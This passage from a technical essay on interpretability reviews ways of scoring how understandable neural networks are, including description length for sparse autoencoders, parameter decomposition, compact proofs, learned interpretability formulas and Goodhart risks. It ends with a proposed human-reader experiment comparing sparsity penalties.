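### Counting bits instead of latents

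An SAE's L0 doesn't depend on how many latents its dictionary contains. At a fixed reconstruction error, a larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0, so someone who minimises L0 alone should keep widening the dictionary until every input has its own entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead count the bits it takes to send the activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to give its strength, which takes $B$ bits, and identify it among $D$ latents, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits. The description length is therefore at most about

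$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

The table applies this formula to GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength:

| Description | Values to send | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Ordinary SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257<sup>128</sup> | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE has the shortest description either way, but correcting the error makes its lead much smaller. It also has an unfair advantage, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two reproduce the activations exactly.

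A short description can still be unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means a reader can understand each latent separately and then add the explanations together. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, so nobody could learn how each pair behaves. Ordinary SAEs meet the requirement because they add up their latents' directions. But they meet it only for the reconstruction, and later layers of the model may respond to two features together in a way that neither explains alone.

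In the experiment on handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs with larger dictionaries learned something close to whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. Strokes seem the most useful of the three, but the researchers judged this themselves by looking at pictures of the latents.

Description length also discourages some feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent for "A and B together" always lowers L0. But if A and B are independent, specifying which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with three, so the third latent increases description length. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent reduces it to 0.685 bits.

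It doesn't prevent feature absorption in an ordinary SAE. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird:

| Dictionary | Bits per input |
|---|---|
| "Animal" active for every animal, "bird" for birds | 0.755 |
| "Animal" active only for other animals, "bird" for birds | 0.573 |
| "Bird" sent only when "animal" is active | 0.569 |

The last option is the best, but it requires an SAE that arranges its latents in a tree, as Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest. Without a tree, the shortest description is the one in which the "animal" latent does not activate on birds.

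*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare ordinary SAEs with codes that activate latents in blocks. If 4,000 latents are grouped into blocks of four, naming 8 of the 1,000 blocks takes about 64 bits, while naming the same 32 latents individually takes about 265. Blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions. But readers then have to understand each block as a whole, and description length doesn't measure how hard that is.

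Ayonrinde and colleagues left training on description length to future work.

### Splitting up the weights

A short description of a network's activations doesn't explain how the network computes them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to weights. It splits a network's weights into components that are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input. The components must add up to the original weights, so that they describe the network the developer trained.

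The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but every component took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the components with much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs on a given input. Training then removes random amounts of the other pieces and checks that the output stays the same.

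Random removal can miss a harmful combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that looks for the removal amounts that change the output most, much like the test a commenter proposed for Drori's circuits. The adversary penalizes feature splitting. Suppose the original weight is 1, and a decomposition splits it into a piece of weight 1 for poems, another of weight 1 for recipes, and a leftover of −1 to make the sum correct. On a poem, the first piece alone gives the right answer. If the model didn't need the other two, keeping either of them would do no harm, but keeping the recipe piece while removing the leftover doubles the weight.

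They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

The definition of simplicity still had a loophole. A piece that reads one direction can do one job when the activations point along it and an unrelated job when they point the opposite way, yet it counts as one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that training exploited this, and added a penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is needed. The penalty for one piece needed on 1,000 tokens is $1000\times\log_2 1001\approx 9{,}967$, while the total for two pieces needed on 500 tokens each is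 about 8,969, so separating the jobs now lowers the penalty. They expect there may be other loopholes they haven't identified.

The adversary also succeeds if it searches for long enough. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's (0 means identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

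The evidence for legibility is a test in which a language model sees several texts, all but one of which activate a given piece, and tries to pick out the exception. The pieces did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. The paper also calls the length of the weights used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation, which depends on how the pieces interact.

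### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

Drori's smallest circuits were short partly because they left out things that mattered. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) devised a measure that penalizes such omissions. They used an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and counted the operations needed to check the proof. For any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover, the proof must use the worst case.

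They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models do this with an attention head that attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next one down, then copies what it attends to. Here are four of their 102 kinds of proof, with averages over all the models:

| Proof | Operations to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
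| Analyse the model's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with cruder estimates of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

A proof's length means little without the minimum accuracy it guarantees, since proving that accuracy is at least 0% is trivial. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method measures both an explanation's simplicity and its accuracy. Shorter proofs required more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

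The method can expose a wrong explanation. Earlier researchers thought they understood small networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, a generalisation of arithmetic. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found structure those researchers had missed and used it to prove bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the new explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended proofs of this kind to a layer of neurons that performs clock arithmetic.

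For larger models, the main obstacle is patternless error. Suppose 100 parts of a model each differ from the explanation by 0.01. If the signs are random, the total error is typically about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for an error of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A weak guarantee may therefore result from harmless noise, even if a person who read the explanation could predict the model's behavior well. A computer can also check a short proof that few people could follow, and no one measured how long readers took.

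Researchers have already trained on a score derived from a proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct several layers from one set of latents. A proof takes less computation if a single latent accounts for most of each neuron's input, so training penalized contributions from the others. The largest latent's share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with essentially no extra reconstruction error, but raising it to 92% increased the error by 25%.

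At a penalty strength of 1,000, the crosscoder recovered only half as much of the model's performance in the middle layer as one trained without the penalty. But its latents were about as easy to describe. When GPT-4o used descriptions of the latents to predict where they were active, it recognised 88% of active examples, compared with 90% without the penalty, and 92% of inactive ones, compared with 91%.

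### Learning the score from people

Researchers could also ask people which models they understand and fit a score to the answers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, did this for mathematical formulas. In an online survey, 334 people estimated formulas' outputs or judged how they behave, for example whether they stay within bounds, and said how confident they were. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted

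$$79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_o-3.4\,n_f-4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines, and $n_c$ a measure of how deeply those are nested. Each sample combined the answers about all formulas that shared the same four values. On samples left out of the fitting, the score explained 54% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74.

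Virgolin and colleagues then searched for formulas that fit 13 data sets, balancing accuracy against either the learned score or plain length. On most of the data sets, the learned score led to more accurate formulas. These were often slightly longer but contained fewer sines and logarithms. Virgolin and colleagues call them arguably more interpretable but didn't test them on people.

The learned score also has loopholes. The formula sin *x* loses at least 4.3 points, while its approximation *x* − *x*·*x*·*x*/6 loses 3.8, so the approximation counts as simpler. Most people who know what a sine is would disagree. The survey formulas had at most 31 symbols, while the search allowed up to 100. A formula with 99 symbols of plain arithmetic would score about 35, which is better than the score for guessing among the survey's four options with complete confidence. The searches mostly produced much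 shorter formulas, so they didn't test formulas this long.

A follow-up paper, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), collected users' judgments during the search. A user repeatedly chose the more interpretable of two formulas, and a small neural network trained on those choices guided the search. The user was shown the formulas for which the network's estimates were most uncertain. Because these formulas came from the search itself, the network kept training on the kind of formula the search was producing. Each user had a separate score, which partly answers Feitelson's objection that readers differ. The 61 participants tended to prefer the resulting formulas to ones found with a standard score.

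But they chose what looked interpretable, and Daka and colleagues found with unit tests that code can look more readable without being easier to understand. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem in their search by timing people.

Developers who repeatedly retrain a learned reward on new human feedback can slow the decline in real quality, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested learned rewards based on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, made by a larger reward model in place of people, and found that a simple formula predicts the gains from optimising them. With a similar formula for readability, researchers could estimate how many human judgements they need before they optimise a learned score harder.

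### Limiting the damage

Since all of these scores have known gaps, researchers also need ways to use an imperfect score safely. The simplest is to optimize it less. In the crosscoder experiment, a researcher who stopped at a share of 60% would have had half of the possible improvement with almost no downside. It is hard to know where to stop, though, because the score itself keeps improving.

Combining scores helps if their errors differ. Suppose two scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with understanding and their errors are independent. Their average has a correlation of 0.63, and the best of 1,000 models chosen by the average should be 2.05 standard deviations above the mean in understanding, compared with 1.62 if chosen by one score alone. If the errors are identical, averaging changes nothing. Lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Cognitive Complexity would make a poor combination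 because all three largely measure size. A count of circuit nodes and a strict test of faithfulness would make a better one, because deleting nodes that matter improves the node count but worsens the faithfulness score.

How researchers combine the scores also matters. If a trick model is 6 standard deviations above average on one score and 2 below on the other, the mean of its two scores is 2 above, which still looks very good. Ranking models by the worse of their two scores puts it near the bottom.

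The remaining safeguard is to keep one comprehension measure out of both training and model selection. A team that trains 100 models, tests readers on all of them and publishes the best result has used the readers' results to select a model, and should test the winner on new readers. The crosscoder experiment kept its check out of training, but the check covered only the descriptions, so it didn't detect the loss of faithfulness. A held-out measure should test how well people can predict what the full model does.

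### An experiment with readers

Nobody has yet run the experiment needed to address the disagreement, in which people read models trained at several strengths of a simplicity penalty. Weight-sparse transformers like those of Gao and colleagues would be suitable. Researchers could train four groups of models on the same text, one dense and three capped at one nonzero weight in 10, 100 or 1,000. They would need to widen the sparser models until all four groups have the same loss. Otherwise a model might be easier to predict only because it has learned less.

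The researchers would choose the tasks before seeing any circuits and extract every circuit with the same search. Each circuit would have to pass the same faithfulness test, in which an adversary chooses what happens to the parts of the model left out of the circuit. If a circuit has to be huge to pass, it should stay in the experiment, because excluding it would make an unreadable model look more readable than it is. The researchers should use the best current tools to describe the dense models' neurons.

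Readers would study circuits without knowing the hypothesis or how strong the penalty was. They might guess that a tidy diagram came from a sparse model, so the diagrams should all have the same layout and a computer should mark the answers. Every reader would see circuits from all four groups but never two for the same task, because what they learned from the first would help them with the second.

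They would then predict the full model's output on new inputs, chosen by someone who hasn't seen the circuits. If the model is right 90% of the time, a reader who has learned nothing can score 90% by always predicting the right answer. Half the inputs should therefore be ones the model gets wrong, which reduces that reader's score to 50%. A comparison group would see examples of the model's behaviour but no circuits, to show how much the circuits add.

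The main question is whether the correlation between circuit size (reversed, so that smaller counts as simpler) and correct predictions is weaker under a strong penalty than without one. To compare two correlations, statisticians first transform each with

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which turns 0.5 into 0.549 and 0.1 into 0.100. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

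$$n=3+2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.549-0.100}\right)^2\approx 81$$

circuits. Detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would take about 276. These must be largely independent, so 81 circuits for Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks would not be enough, and the researchers would have to write about 60 more.

Each circuit also needs several readers. If differences between circuits account for a fifth of the variance in individual results, as in the earlier example about code, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.5 with nine readers per circuit. Four groups of 81 circuits would then require 2,916 readings. At half an hour per reading and $50 an hour, they would cost about $73,000, plus the cost of the comparison group. The same data would be enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 percentage points in average accuracy between two groups, if the standard deviation across circuits is 10 points.

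A weaker correlation wouldn't prove a Goodhart effect, though, because a strict cap may make all circuits similar in size, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities varies less. If the spread halves and nothing else changes, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28. The researchers should therefore also compare how much accuracy changes for each node removed, and choose tasks that give a similar spread of sizes in every group.

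The possible results would favour different views:

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Predictions improve with every stronger penalty, including predictions of failures | Gao's, that sparsity is a good target for now |
| Predictions improve at first, then get worse while circuits keep shrinking | Sharkey and colleagues', that sparsity breaks down under enough pressure |
| Circuits shrink but predictions never improve | Wentworth's, that the penalty imposes the wrong structure |
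| Predictions improve only under the strictest cap | The commenter's, that a weak penalty leaves the model a mess |
| People predict the dense models as well as the sparse ones | Cammarata's, that a penalty is unnecessary |
| Readers disagree widely about which circuits are clear, whatever the penalty | Feitelson's, that no score suits everyone |

More than one of these could be true at once. But if people who read the circuits did no better than the comparison group, the problem would be with circuits as explanations, whichever penalty was used.

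Researchers could also use the readers' answers to test better scores. They could compute a description length or a learned score for the same circuits and see which best predicts the readers' accuracy. They should set aside some of the circuits for a final check of the chosen score.
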